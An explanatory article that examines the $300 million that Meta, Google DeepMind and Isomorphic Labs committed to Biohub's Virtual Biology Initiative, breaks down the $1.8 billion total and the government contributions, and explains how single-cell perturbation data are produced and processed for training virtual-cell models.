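# The $300 million from Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs for Biohub's open biology data

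## The October 2026 agreement and the organisations behind it

On 7 October 2026 Meta, Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs jointly committed $300 million to the Virtual Biology Initiative. The nonprofit research organisation Biohub runs this five-year programme to produce open data for AI models of cells. *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026), Biohub's press release announcing the agreement, states that the money is for "the technologies and multi-modal datasets needed to build predictive models of life". Multi-modal datasets combine several kinds of measurement, such as microscope images of cells and counts of their active genes.

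The US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) joined on the same day. Biohub puts the total contributions, including its own, at $1.8 billion, which includes datasets the government had already paid for. The new data will eventually be public, but companies that fund data may use it first. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push* that Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, said this head start would last one year.

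### Virtual cells and the data they need

A virtual cell is an AI model meant to predict how a cell responds to a change, such as a drug or an edited gene. A human cell has roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and at any moment some are highly active and others are silent. If a researcher adds a drug to liver cells, this pattern shifts over the next few hours. Genes for the enzymes that break down drugs may become more active, and others may go silent. Given a description of the liver cell and the drug, a virtual cell would predict which genes become more or less active, and by how much. The researcher could then run the experiment to check the predictions. If they were accurate often enough, a laboratory could try thousands of drugs on a computer and run experiments only on the few that looked promising.

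Two kinds of data matter for training such a model. Single-cell data are measurements of individual cells, most often of which genes are active in each one. Older methods ground up a piece of tissue and measured the average, which hid the difference between a liver cell and the immune cell next to it. Perturbation data are measurements of cells after a deliberate change, such as adding a drug, compared with cells left alone. Researchers need the untouched cells because measuring gene activity usually destroys the cell, so they can't measure the same cell before and after the change.

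Single-cell data on undisturbed cells are plentiful, and a model could in principle learn a lot from them, but they show only which genes are active together. Say that genes A and B are both unusually active in diseased liver cells. A may be driving B, B may be driving A, or a third gene may be driving both. A drug that blocks A will reduce B's activity only in the first case. Researchers can distinguish that case from the others with a perturbation experiment, in which they switch A off in a dish of cells and see whether B changes.

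According to 朱 (2026), in *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸*, an article from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, existing biological data mostly describe genes, proteins and the states of cells, while systematic records of how cells change after an intervention are too few and are scattered across databases with no common standard. Rives told Reuters that current datasets run to hundreds of millions of cells and that an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions (KSL, *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*). In April he had told Axios that most current datasets contain about a billion cells, so their current size is a little unclear. Because a drug's effect on liver cells may be a poor guide to its effect on neurons, Biohub also wants response data from far more cell types and conditions than anyone has yet studied.

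Open data are data that anyone may obtain and reuse under a stated licence. The licence matters because it may forbid some uses, such as commercial use, even when anyone can download the data. When Biohub launched the initiative in April, it promised to make the data it generates "open and freely available", but did not name a licence or mention any period of exclusive use.

### Biohub

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and his wife Priscilla Chan, a former pediatrician, co-founded Biohub in 2016. Until November 2025 it was one part of a wider philanthropy, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which was long known for funding education and housing. That month, the couple turned their giving towards the use of AI in biology, and the Initiative brought its scientific work together under the Biohub name. Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* noted that the shift was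 controversial among communities that had benefited from the earlier projects. A tuition-free school that Chan had opened in East Palo Alto, California, was due to close at the end of the 2025–26 school year.

As part of the same change, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative bought EvolutionaryScale, a company that built large AI systems for the life sciences, for an undisclosed price. The company's 50 employees joined Biohub. Rives, EvolutionaryScale's co-founder and chief scientist, became Biohub's head of science, in charge of experiments, data and AI. He is a computer scientist known for early work on language models of biology, some of it done at Meta. He kept his posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Broad Institute, which is one of the initiative's partners.

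Biohub (2025) set itself four "grand challenges" at that point, the first of which was to build a unified AI model of the cell. The others concern imaging, instruments for watching inflammation as it happens, and reprogramming the immune system. Biohub also planned to expand its computing tenfold, to 10,000 graphics processors (the chips that train most AI models) by 2028. The virtual cell was therefore a declared goal, with a team and a computing budget, almost a year before the three companies contributed money.

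Biohub is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it pays no federal income tax on its charitable work and may not distribute profits to owners or insiders. In the October announcement, Biohub describes the companies as "investing" $300 million, but a charity has no shares to sell. Any return to the companies therefore has to come from the data or from what they can build with it.

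The same status separates Biohub from Meta. Zuckerberg leads Meta and co-founded Biohub, but Meta is a listed company that answers to its shareholders. Its contribution comes from company resources, whereas the $500 million that Biohub pledged in April is philanthropic money. News reports correctly call Biohub "Zuckerberg-backed", but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that Meta had already been funding it.

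### The launch in April 2026

Biohub announced the Virtual Biology Initiative on 29 April 2026. In the launch statement, Biohub (2026) argued that a high-accuracy predictive model of the cell had become conceivable for the first time, but would take "orders of magnitude more data than is currently available". No single institution could produce that much, so Biohub meant its $500 million to start a worldwide effort and attract other funders. It reserved $100 million of this for research outside Biohub.

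Biohub cited two precedents, the Human Genome Project and the Protein Data Bank. It said the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, succeeded because leading laboratories united behind one goal. The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of protein structures to which researchers around the world have contributed for decades. Biohub's own Billion Cells Project is a smaller precedent. Biohub launched it in 2025 to ease the shortage of data for biological AI models. It coordinates 17 projects at institutions including MIT, Stanford and ETH Zurich, with two makers of sequencing equipment, 10x Genomics and Ultima Genomics, as industry partners.

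Biohub's near-term aim is to build a model that predicts how cells behave. Its long-term aim, stated in the subtitle of its announcement, is to speed up "the cure and prevention of all disease". Rives spoke to the press mostly about the near-term aim. He said in Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* (2026) that he thought there was "a path" to accurate predictive models of the cell, but acknowledged that nobody yet knows how quickly such models improve as the data grow. Axios added that curing all disease would probably take more than five years and more than $500 million. By October, Rives was offering a timeline, with a first dataset in about a year and accurate predictive models within five years.

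### The three companies

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and makes most of its money from advertising. It also develops AI models, and some years ago its researchers built models of proteins. Its business is the furthest from medicine of the three company funders. It is also the only one whose chief executive co-founded Biohub, which receives the money.

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Its best-known work in biology is AlphaFold, a series of models whose second version showed that AI could predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks alone. Demis Hassabis, who leads the laboratory, and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. The third version also predicts how proteins join with DNA, RNA and small molecules, a category that includes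 most pills. A virtual cell would have to model many thousands of kinds of molecule acting on one another at once, which AlphaFold does not do.

Isomorphic Labs designs medicines with AI. Hassabis founded the London company within Alphabet in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, and he is also its chief executive. Its main product, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, is a proprietary set of models that estimates, among other things, how tightly a candidate drug will bind to its target. GEN's *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery* lists Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson among the company's partners. Isomorphic Labs has promising preclinical results, from the stage before tests in people, and is preparing its first clinical trials. Its president, Max Jaderberg, called the company a "founding member" of the Virtual Biology Initiative in October, although Biohub had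 launched the initiative more than five months earlier.

### How independent the funders are

The three companies in the agreement belong to two corporate groups, Alphabet and Meta, which compete in advertising and AI models. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs are both part of Alphabet. R&D World calls them siblings, both headed by Hassabis.

Isomorphic is the less simple case because it has outside investors. Its first external funding was a $600 million round in spring 2025, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, as BioCentury's *Isomorphic’s $600M funding among four megarounds* (2025) reported. It raised another $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion on 17 November 2026, six weeks after the Biohub agreement. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts the total at $7.7 billion. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that Greenoaks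 and Sequoia Capital led the latest round, and that the other investors included Andreessen Horowitz, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the UK's Sovereign AI Fund. Alphabet also put in more money, as did its own investment funds, GV and CapitalG. Isomorphic therefore has shareholders who own no part of Google DeepMind and who will expect it to look after its own interests, even though the same person runs both.

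Meta is helping to pay for a programme that its chief executive's own charity started, so its contribution is weaker evidence that the data is worth the price than one from an unconnected company would be. The tie does not make the contribution improper, and the data could be just as useful to Meta if a stranger had founded Biohub. Alphabet's two companies, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, have no such tie to Biohub, so their decision to pay is better evidence. It is hard to tell how much better, because Biohub announced only the joint $300 million and did not break it down by company.

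### The research institutes and other partners

Besides the funders, the effort includes research institutes and consortia, most of which had signed up in April. The table compares the April and October announcements.

| Organisation | What it is | Named in April 2026 | Named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute | Nonprofit bioscience institute in Seattle | Yes | Yes |
| Arc Institute | Nonprofit institute for AI and biology that works with Stanford, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco | Yes | No |
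| Broad Institute | Genomic medicine institute of the MIT and Harvard community | Yes | Yes |
| Gladstone Institutes | Nonprofit biomedical research institute in San Francisco | No | Yes |
| Wellcome Sanger Institute | Genome research institute in the UK | Yes | Yes |
| Human Cell Atlas | Consortium of more than 3,900 members that is mapping all human cells | Yes | Yes |
| Human Protein Atlas | Sweden-based programme, begun in 2003, that is mapping all human proteins | Yes | Yes |
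| Nvidia | Chipmaker; supplies computing infrastructure, software and expertise | Yes | Yes |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Organisation that helps donors fund science; seeks further money for the data | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | US government department with national laboratories and supercomputers | No | Yes |
| NIH | US government agency for medical research | No | Yes |

The institutes' commitment is looser than the funders'. In October, Biohub described them as committed to working together, partly within the initiative and partly through "independent efforts" towards the same goal, but gave no sums for them. The Allen Institute had made the largest commitment among them in April, when it promised to contribute large datasets, biological models and research tools. Others mainly offered experience, such as Broad scientists' foundational work on Perturb-Seq, a method that edits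 genes in many cells and then measures gene activity in each one.

Arc's absence from the October list is the most notable change among the institutes. Arc has its own virtual cell programme, and its co-founder Patrick Hsu was quoted in support of the April announcement. Biohub gave no reason for leaving Arc off the October list, or for adding Gladstone. The April announcement described the institutes only as having "plans to partner", so Arc may have withdrawn, its plan may never have become firm, or Biohub may simply have chosen different names for the press release.

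## Who pays what, and how much of it is new

The $1.8 billion is the sum of four contributions, and the government has already spent more than a quarter of it. Biohub describes the total as "funding, data, computation, and new measurement technology", so it includes both cash and in-kind contributions (data, equipment, computing or staff time).

| Contributor | Amount | Cash or in kind | New in October 2026? | Period |
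|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | Philanthropic money, spent mostly on its own research | No, pledged in April | Five years |
| Department of Energy | More than $500 million | Laboratory research, instruments and computing; cash share not stated | Newly announced, but possibly from existing budgets | Five years |
| NIH | More than $500 million | In kind: existing datasets and databases | No, earlier federal spending | Already spent |
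| Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | $300 million together | Presented as funding; cash share not stated | Yes | Not stated |

About $800 million of the $1.8 billion headline total was new in October: $500 million from the Department of Energy and $300 million from the companies. The rest is Biohub's April pledge and the NIH's past spending. The companies therefore supply about 17% of the headline total but about 38% of the new money.

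Even $800 million may be too high an estimate of the new money. If the Department of Energy pays its share from budgets it would have spent on similar research anyway, the new money falls towards $300 million, nearly all of it from the companies.

Biohub writes that the companies are investing in the Virtual Biology Initiative itself, whereas the department is investing "toward the international effort". Rives told Reuters that the government-funded work would run in parallel. A machine-written summary above KSL's copy of the Reuters story wrongly describes the government and tech firms as "investing $1.8 billion in Biohub". Biohub is itself providing $500 million, the NIH's $500 million paid for data that already exist, and the department appears to be spending its share mainly through its own laboratories. The $300 million is the only outside money that Biohub describes as going into the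 initiative. It raises the initiative's own budget by 60%, from $500 million to $800 million.

### The National Institutes of Health

The NIH is contributing datasets, repositories and knowledge bases that earlier federal programmes paid for. Its announcement, *NIH Launches Bio Genesis Mission to Build SI-Ready Data for Predictive Models* (2026), lists collections catalogued by the National Library of Medicine and biological atlases that NIH programmes are already developing. SI stands for "super intelligence", the NIH's term for what Biohub calls AI. The announcement gives no figure for new funding.

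The $500 million is thus what the data cost to produce, which is a poor guide to their value for building a virtual cell. Some of the data could be worth more than they cost, because nobody has to repeat the experiments. But researchers could already download much of what the NIH holds, so the agreement gives them less than the figure suggests.

The agreement adds a plan for Biohub and the NIH to work together on putting suitable datasets into a standard form for training AI models. That could be a lot of work. Speaking about scientific data in general, Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, that making existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort". Biohub and the NIH have not put a price on this work, although it may be the most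 useful part of the NIH's contribution.

The government had also announced some of this before. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out scientific challenges in July. One of them, "Predicting Living Systems", commits the health and energy departments and three other agencies to combining their biological datasets with AI models and automated laboratories. The NIH links its work with Biohub to that challenge. The $5 billion, like the $1.8 billion, includes datasets and facilities as well as research awards, so adding the two totals could count some resources twice.

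### The Department of Energy

The department's share is harder to classify. It runs 17 national laboratories with machines that few universities could afford. Its contribution will use supercomputers, X-ray and neutron scattering, robotic laboratories and cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules with electrons. Gil named the Joint Genome Institute and the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory among the facilities involved.

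Both facilities are decades old. The DOE Office of Science (2026) listed the Joint Genome Institute in a March presentation as part of its Biological and Environmental Research programme, so the institute already had a budget. Scientists who win a place at such facilities can usually use them free of charge if they publish their results. Some of the $500 million may therefore be the value assigned to instrument time that the department would have given to biologists anyway. Even so, the agreement could change what the instruments measure. A planned series of measurements on human cells would be more useful for training a model than the same hours divided among unrelated projects.

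Spread evenly over five years, $500 million is $100 million a year. The biology programme had $854 million in the 2026 fiscal year, down from $900 million two years earlier, so the Biohub work would take about 12% of its budget if the programme paid for everything. For 2027, the White House asked Congress to cut that budget to $396 million, while a House bill would provide $800 million, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). At the White House's figure, the Biohub work would take a quarter of the budget. The administration promised this large sum for cell research a few months after it proposed cutting more than half the budget of the programme that contains one of the main facilities for such research.

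The department's biology programme may pay only part of the contribution, or none of it. Biohub says the contribution runs through the Genesis Mission, a federal effort launched in November 2025 that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. A different part of the department is responsible for supercomputers, so the cost could fall on several budgets.

Funding for the Genesis Mission is uncertain. Wilkinson reported on 23 November that Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for it, and that both chambers had rejected the White House's $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. The Biohub work would take more than a fifth of that. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

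The U.S. Department of Energy has funded earlier Genesis work largely from money it already had. According to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), $320 million of awards in December 2025 came from that year's tax law and other appropriations, which Congress had already approved. In July 2026 the department found another $250 million for research awards in its own budget. By November there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis, but he disputed them in Zhang's interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). He had said in June, in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), that his efforts would last only if Congress appropriated more for research and wrote the Genesis Mission into law.

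An American agency generally can't commit money that Congress has not yet approved, and Congress approves most research spending a year at a time. In a five-year figure, the money for the later years is therefore only planned. According to Particle.news' *U.S. and Japan Commit $1 Billion to Advance Genesis Mission*, a machine-written news summary, the department's agreement with Japan on AI for science, also $500 million from each side over five years, was explicitly subject to future appropriations. The same limit applies to the Biohub work even if the agreement doesn't mention it.

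The department can probably find $100 million a year if it wants to. That is only about 1% of the budget of its Office of Science, which had $8.4 billion in 2026 and would get slightly more under the House bill. It is much less likely that all of the money will be on top of what the government would have spent on biology without Biohub.

### Biohub's own money

Besides the $100 million for outside research, Biohub's pledge includes $400 million for its own work, mostly for technology. One project is cryo-electron tomography, which produces three-dimensional images of the inside of a frozen cell in near-atomic detail. Another is microscopy that can image millions to billions of cells in living tissue. Biohub is also developing the tools researchers need to alter molecules, cells, tissues and whole organisms in perturbation experiments.

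Some of the $400 million will also pay for data. Biohub wrote in April that its internal funding would "help drive data generation within Biohub", but did not say how much would go to data and how much to instruments. The $100 million for outside groups is also meant to support both data production across the field and advances in experimental technology.

Biohub's wording doesn't make clear which of these the company money resembles. In October it described the $300 million as paying for both technologies and datasets, in almost the same words it had used in April for the whole initiative. The difference matters because a new microscope may take years to produce data that a company can train a model on.

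The exclusive period suggests that a good part of the money is for data. Biohub can give the companies early use of the data they fund only if it can identify those data. That is much easier if a company pays for a particular set of experiments than if it helps pay for a microscope that dozens of projects will use.

There is little evidence of how the companies' $300 million will be divided between Biohub's own laboratories, which could run many of the experiments, and other institutions. Rives told Axios in April that he hoped other funders would add to the $100 million for outside groups. If all the company money went there, that fund would quadruple to $400 million and match what Biohub spends internally. The company money is probably closer in purpose to the data-producing part of Biohub's two budgets than to the instrument-building part.

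### Partners without a price, and the next funders

Biohub has put no dollar value on Nvidia's help, and the $1.8 billion total for the four main contributions excludes it. It is also unclear whether Nvidia is giving computing away, selling it at a discount or mainly lending its engineers. Nvidia sells most of the processors used to train AI models, so helping a charity that plans to run 10,000 of them may also be good for its business.

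Renaissance Philanthropy is looking for more donors. It designs programmes with a fixed end date and a specific scientific aim, so that donors can support research they could not organise themselves. Biohub has not credited it with bringing in the three companies, so Renaissance's results so far are hard to judge.

Biohub plans to approach drug companies and philanthropies next. No large drug company has joined so far, and any that did would presumably want the same early use of the data as the current company funders. Philanthropies may not need it, and Rives described the exclusive period as something for commercial funders. Philanthropic gifts could therefore pay for data that become public immediately, although Biohub has not promised that.

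### What is known about the $300 million

The $300 million is the combined total from all three companies, although some reports said it was the amount from each. Biohub wrote that they are investing it "collectively", Reuters used "jointly", and Constantin wrote "between them". The $300 million is included in the overall total of $1.8 billion, which would be $2.4 billion if each company were investing $300 million.

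Biohub did not announce how the companies split the $300 million. If they split it equally, each would pay $100 million, and two-thirds of the total would come from Alphabet's two companies. But one company could be paying most of it and another a token amount. A smaller share from Meta would be stronger evidence that the data have commercial value.

It is also unclear whether all of the $300 million is cash. Biohub calls the companies "funding partners" and lists Nvidia's in-kind help separately, which suggests that most of it is. But technology companies often give computing when they support science. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced $800 million of partner support for the Genesis Mission, which included computing credits, access to AI models and expertise as well as direct funding. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Google's part was $40 million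 in cloud credits and AI tokens (units of paid model use). By November, the industry's commitments to Genesis had reached $2.5 billion, and Wilkinson described them as computing, model access, tokens "and more".

Cloud credits can pay for storing and processing measurements, but they can't buy the chemicals, cells or technicians' time needed to produce them. If $100 million of the $300 million were credits, only $200 million would be left for experiments. Credits also cost the company providing them less than their list price, so it would be giving up less than the headline figure.

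Biohub gave no payment dates either. Its own pledge and the Department of Energy's both run for five years. If the companies' money does too, it comes to $60 million a year. Rives expects a first dataset in about a year, so some of the money may arrive early, but Biohub could pay for that dataset from its April pledge. Biohub also did not say whether the companies must pay the whole sum or can stop if the first data are disappointing.

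The legal form of the payments would answer some of these questions, but Biohub has not described it. Four arrangements are plausible:

- A gift would leave Biohub the most freedom. But a pure gift brings the donor nothing of substance in return, and these companies get early use of the data.
- A grant would tie the money to an agreed purpose, often with payment in stages and regular reports. The terms could also cover early use.
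- A research contract would buy specified work. It could name the cells and the experiments, and let a company withhold payment if Biohub did not deliver.
- A membership fee would buy a place in a group with set rights. Jaderberg's description of Isomorphic Labs as a "founding member" fits this best, though people use the phrase loosely.

A grant or a membership with written data rights fits the known facts better than a simple gift. The three companies may have signed different agreements. Biohub's word "investing" does little to identify the type of agreement, because Biohub also used it for the Department of Energy's contribution.

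Biohub's tax return for 2026 could give more details. American charities must make their annual returns public, and this one should show the total contributions Biohub received that year, though it is not due until 2027 and may not name the donors. Meta and Alphabet would not normally itemise a payment of this size in their accounts, because each takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

The terms that would matter most to other scientists are those on who chooses which data to collect. A drug designer might want to know how diseased tissue responds to thousands of drug-like molecules, while an academic biologist might prefer data on cell types that no company has a reason to study. The companies are providing $300 million of the initiative's $800 million budget, so even without a formal vote they could strongly influence that choice by paying for some experiments and not others.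 Chan told Reuters that she and her colleagues had always treated the work as "a community asset, not just for one group". Biohub also wants researchers from different institutions to define scientific questions together. But it has not announced a committee, voting rule or other procedure for deciding which cells to measure first, or said whether the companies have a part in that decision.

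## What will be measured and how it becomes training data

Biohub has not published a list of the experiments that the companies' $300 million will pay for. The most detailed guide to its plans is *A path towards AI-scale, interoperable biological data* (Aevermann, Califano and colleagues, 2025), which dates from October 2025, when Biohub was still one part of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The paper proposed four large single-cell datasets.

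| Planned dataset | Cells | What differs from cell to cell |
|---|---|---|
| Gene edits | 250 million | Which gene researchers alter, across many cell types |
| People and mice | 100 million | Natural genetic differences among 10,000 people and 100 mice |
| Animal species | 100 million | Which of 25 species the cell comes from |
| Drugs | 70 million | Which drug-like molecule researchers add |

Perturbation data, which comes from cells deliberately changed with a gene edit or a drug, covers 320 million of these 520 million cells. The new money could pay for many more cells, but perturbation data will probably remain the largest part.

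### From a blood sample to a training example

Doctors already treat psoriasis with deucravacitinib, a drug that blocks the protein encoded by the gene TYK2, so it would be useful for a virtual cell to predict what happens in an immune cell when TYK2 stops working. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* (Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment, which used Perturb-seq to measure this for TYK2 and more than 7,600 other genes.

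They started with CD4+ T cells, which help direct the immune response, from the blood of three healthy donors. They stimulated the cells, roughly as an infection would, and measured them three days later. These choices limit what a model can learn. Three people represent very little of human genetic variation, and a gene that matters in an active T cell may do nothing in a resting one. Many laboratories instead use cell lines, which grow indefinitely in a dish and are easy to edit. But many cell lines come from tumours and may respond differently from healthy cells.

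The researchers then gave the cells guides, short pieces of RNA that each lead a blocking protein to one gene. The protein stops the cell from reading the gene but doesn't cut its DNA. About 79% of the guides measurably reduced their target's activity. A cell with a failed guide still gets the label "TYK2 off" even though TYK2 works normally, so a model trained on many such cells would underestimate what TYK2 does. Some genes also reacted to many different edits, probably because the cells were under stress, and a model could wrongly attribute that reaction to a particular gene.

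In a drug experiment, researchers instead add a drug to the dish, and they have to choose a dose and a waiting time. A low dose may do nothing, and a high enough dose of almost anything will poison a cell, so a record labeled only "treated" is of little use for training.

Many laboratories measure gene activity with a machine that traps each cell in a tiny droplet with its own DNA barcode. The cell bursts, the barcode attaches to RNA copies of the cell's active genes, and a sequencer counts them. Moonen and colleagues counted an average of 13,679 RNA molecules per cell, which is only part of what a cell contains, so a weakly active gene can register as zero by chance. Sometimes two cells share a droplet and look like one, and loose RNA from burst cells can make an empty droplet look as if it held a cell.

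The sequencer also reads the guide, which tells researchers which gene they targeted in each cell. This produces two tables, one of gene counts and one of guides. *High-content CRISPR activation screens identify synthetically lethal RNA-based mechanisms*, a cancer study, describes both. In that study, researchers discarded any cell with more than one guide because they could not have told which guide caused a change. Stray guide RNA can still give a cell the wrong label.

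Next, researchers remove poor readings. A dying cell leaks most of its RNA but keeps the RNA inside its mitochondria, the compartments that supply its energy, so a high share of mitochondrial RNA usually means a damaged cell. Laboratories set different limits. *A Perturb-seq map of a differentiation hub reveals synergistic vulnerabilities*, a leukaemia study, used 20%. *Exploratory single-cell multiomics suggests naive CD4+ T cell dysregulation*, an arthritis study, used 15% or 17%, depending on stimulation. *Pro-inflammatory intestinal Th17-cells are tissue-resident, accumulate in the epithelia in Crohn’s disease* used 10%. The filter can hide a real effect, because if a drug kills cells, those that respond most strongly will look like poor readings.

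Two laboratories that run the same experiment get somewhat different numbers because their chemicals, machines and timing differ. Researchers call this a batch effect. The Crohn's study used a program called Harmony to correct for differences between donors. Such programs find similar cells in each batch and adjust their measurements until the batches overlap. But they can't reliably separate technical differences from biological ones. If one laboratory tests only drug A and another tests only drug B, the correction may erase the difference between the drugs' effects. *Virtual Cells* (2025), a review of the field, names over-correction as a persistent problem in combining different kinds of data.

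Planning for batch effects before the experiment is safer. Aevermann and colleagues want most experiments to include a shared tissue type, so that researchers can compare laboratories on the same material. To reduce the effects at their source, the biotechnology company Xaira chemically preserved and froze the cells for *X-Atlas/Orion*, a dataset of eight million cells, before reading them. It reported low batch effects.

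Finally, researchers store the counts in a shared file format with a record of the donor, cell type, stimulation and targeted gene. They can then build a training example in which the model receives the gene activity of untouched T cells and the instruction "TYK2 off", and predicts the gene activity of the edited cells. Training adjusts the model to reduce the gap between its prediction and the measurement. In this experiment, blocking TYK2 affected a group of genes that respond to interferon, a signal cells use against viruses, so a good prediction would include changes in those genes.

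Most genes gave a much weaker signal. Only 12% of the edits significantly changed the activity of more than ten other genes. The researchers also had to pool cells to see the effects, using a median of about 400 cells per targeted gene. Their 2.05 million usable cells yielded about 7,300 comparisons, all in one cell type and one state, so the number of cells in a dataset is a poor guide to how many biological questions researchers can answer with it.

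### Measurements beyond single-cell gene activity

RNA shows which genes a cell is using, but proteins carry out most of the cell's functions, and RNA counts predict protein levels only roughly. Separating a tissue into single cells also destroys its structure. Aevermann and colleagues argue that no single kind of measurement will be enough. They hypothesise that combining several will improve cell models, as combining text and pictures improved other AI models. The analogy is reasonable, but it is not yet evidence that the same will happen with cells.

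Spatial transcriptomics measures gene activity inside an intact slice of tissue. It could show, for example, that immune cells at the edge of a tumour behave differently from those at its centre. Some versions measure only a chosen list of genes, while others cover most genes but mix the signals from neighbouring cells. Both usually work on thin slices of dead tissue, so they can't follow a cell as it changes. The Human Cell Atlas, a Biohub partner, plans to use these methods to extend its maps of cells into three dimensions.

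Cryo-electron tomography works at a much smaller scale. A microscope sends electrons through a frozen sample at many angles, and software combines the results into a three-dimensional image. These images can show how individual molecules fit together inside a cell, which RNA counts cannot. But electrons pass only through very thin samples, so researchers usually have to shave a cell down to a sliver. Each image covers a small part of one cell at one moment, and small or rare proteins are hard to identify.

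To film living tissue, researchers use another kind of microscope, the light-sheet microscope. It illuminates one thin layer at a time, which limits damage from the light and lets them film cells as they move, divide and touch their neighbours. It usually shows only a few kinds of fluorescently labelled molecule, whereas a sequencer can count thousands of genes. Light also scatters in thick tissue, so small, transparent animals are the easiest subjects and human organs are much harder to film. Zebrahub, an atlas that Aevermann and colleagues cite as an example, pairs films of developing zebrafish with genomic data.

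The 2025 plan also includes mass spectrometry, which identifies and counts proteins and other molecules that sequencing misses. NIH (2026) stated that the effort requires studying cells at scales and speeds that current instruments cannot capture.

Combining these measurements is difficult because researchers can rarely take all of them from the same cell. They generally can't freeze and slice a cell for tomography and then count its RNA, so they have to match it with similar cells from another experiment. The match is only as reliable as the records of what each cell was. There are also hundreds of millions of RNA profiles and far fewer tomograms, so a model could learn mostly from the RNA. The *Virtual Cells* review calls this modality imbalance.

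### Common standards and a single access point

Biologists often use several names for the same thing. One immune gene appears as IL2RA in some records and CD25 in others, and a model trained on both would treat them as two genes unless someone matched the names. A drug may have a company code, a generic name and a brand name. Common identifiers solve this by giving each gene, cell type and drug one fixed code. Common standards also specify what a laboratory must record, such as the dose and the time between adding a drug and measuring the cells. If a laboratory leaves out the dose, nobody can work it out later from the RNA.

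In October, Biohub promised "shared standards, common identifiers, and a single point of access". Some of this already existed a year earlier. Aevermann and colleagues described their standard for single-cell RNA as fairly stable and those for imaging and mass spectrometry as still changing quickly. They were also inviting scientists to test a tool that searches several collections at once. A researcher could use it to find healthy liver data from all mammals, limited to studies that used both sequencing and mass spectrometry. Without it, the researcher would have to search each archive and convert the files by hand.

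Under the 2025 plan, data would stay at the institution that produced them, and a single search tool would find them there. This would avoid storing everything twice, but every institution would have to keep its servers fast and available.

The main reason for this design is cost. Aevermann and colleagues estimated that commercial cloud services charge about $50,000 or more to move one petabyte (a million gigabytes) out of their systems. The sequencing company Illumina has generated 3.1 petabytes for its atlas of more than 150 million cells, so downloading it all once would cost about $155,000. With the same amount of data per cell, downloading a trillion-cell dataset once would cost about $1 billion. Most users would need only the tables of gene counts, which are far smaller than the raw data.

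Standardising data also takes time, so the plan was to release datasets before converting them to the common format and then improve them over the following quarters. Early users would have to do more of the cleaning themselves.

### The Billion Cells Project

Biohub has been trying this approach on a smaller scale since February 2025 with the Billion Cells Project, which aims to produce data on one billion individual cells. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *CZI launches Billion Cells Project with 10x Genomics, Ultima Genomics* listed mice, zebrafish and human cells among the first subjects. 10x Genomics supplies the technology that separates and barcodes the cells, and Ultima supplies the sequencers. If the 17 projects use the same equipment, their results should be easier to combine. Scale Bio, which makes a competing kit, joined as a third technology partner in April 2025.

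The first data came out in February 2026, a year after the launch, when the immunologist Marson announced a Perturb-seq dataset in *Launching a Draft Version of the First Installment*. It covers CD4+ T cells, the cell type that Moonen and colleagues studied. His team targeted nearly 12,800 genes, one at a time. They used cells from four donors under three stimulation conditions, according to the dataset's public record, *Genome-scale perturb-seq in primary human CD4+ T cells* (2026). They screened 33.4 million cells and kept 22 million, or about 570 for each gene in each condition.

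*Cell* published the study on 28 August 2026. Gladstone Institutes, where Marson works, described it as the largest contribution to the Billion Cells Project so far. It was much larger than the first genome-wide Perturb-seq study, in 2022, which covered more than 2.5 million cells, according to MIT Biology's *New CRISPR-based map ties every human gene to its function*. Still, its 22 million cells are only 2.2% of the project's goal of a billion. Biohub has not published a running total, but even if each of the 17 projects had contributed as many cells as Marson's, the total would be 374 million, so the project was probably well short of its goal in late 2026.

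The study also found that genes influenced one another very differently in resting and stimulated T cells. A virtual cell may therefore need data on several states of the same cell type, because data on one state may be a poor guide to another.

### How many cells exist and how many a model needs

In April, Rives put current datasets at about a billion cells and told Axios that he hoped to exceed that at least tenfold. In October, he gave a lower figure for current datasets, hundreds of millions of cells.

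The October figure fits the published data better. *Single-Cell Genomics*, an anonymous online reference work, puts the total in published datasets at about 200 million cells by 2026. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with the size of the best-known collections. Illumina's atlas would add at least 150 million. It's very unlikely that the amount of data shrank between the two interviews. The April figure was Axios' paraphrase, and Rives may have been rounding up or including data still in production. The Billion Cells Project and Illumina's atlas each have a target of a billion cells.

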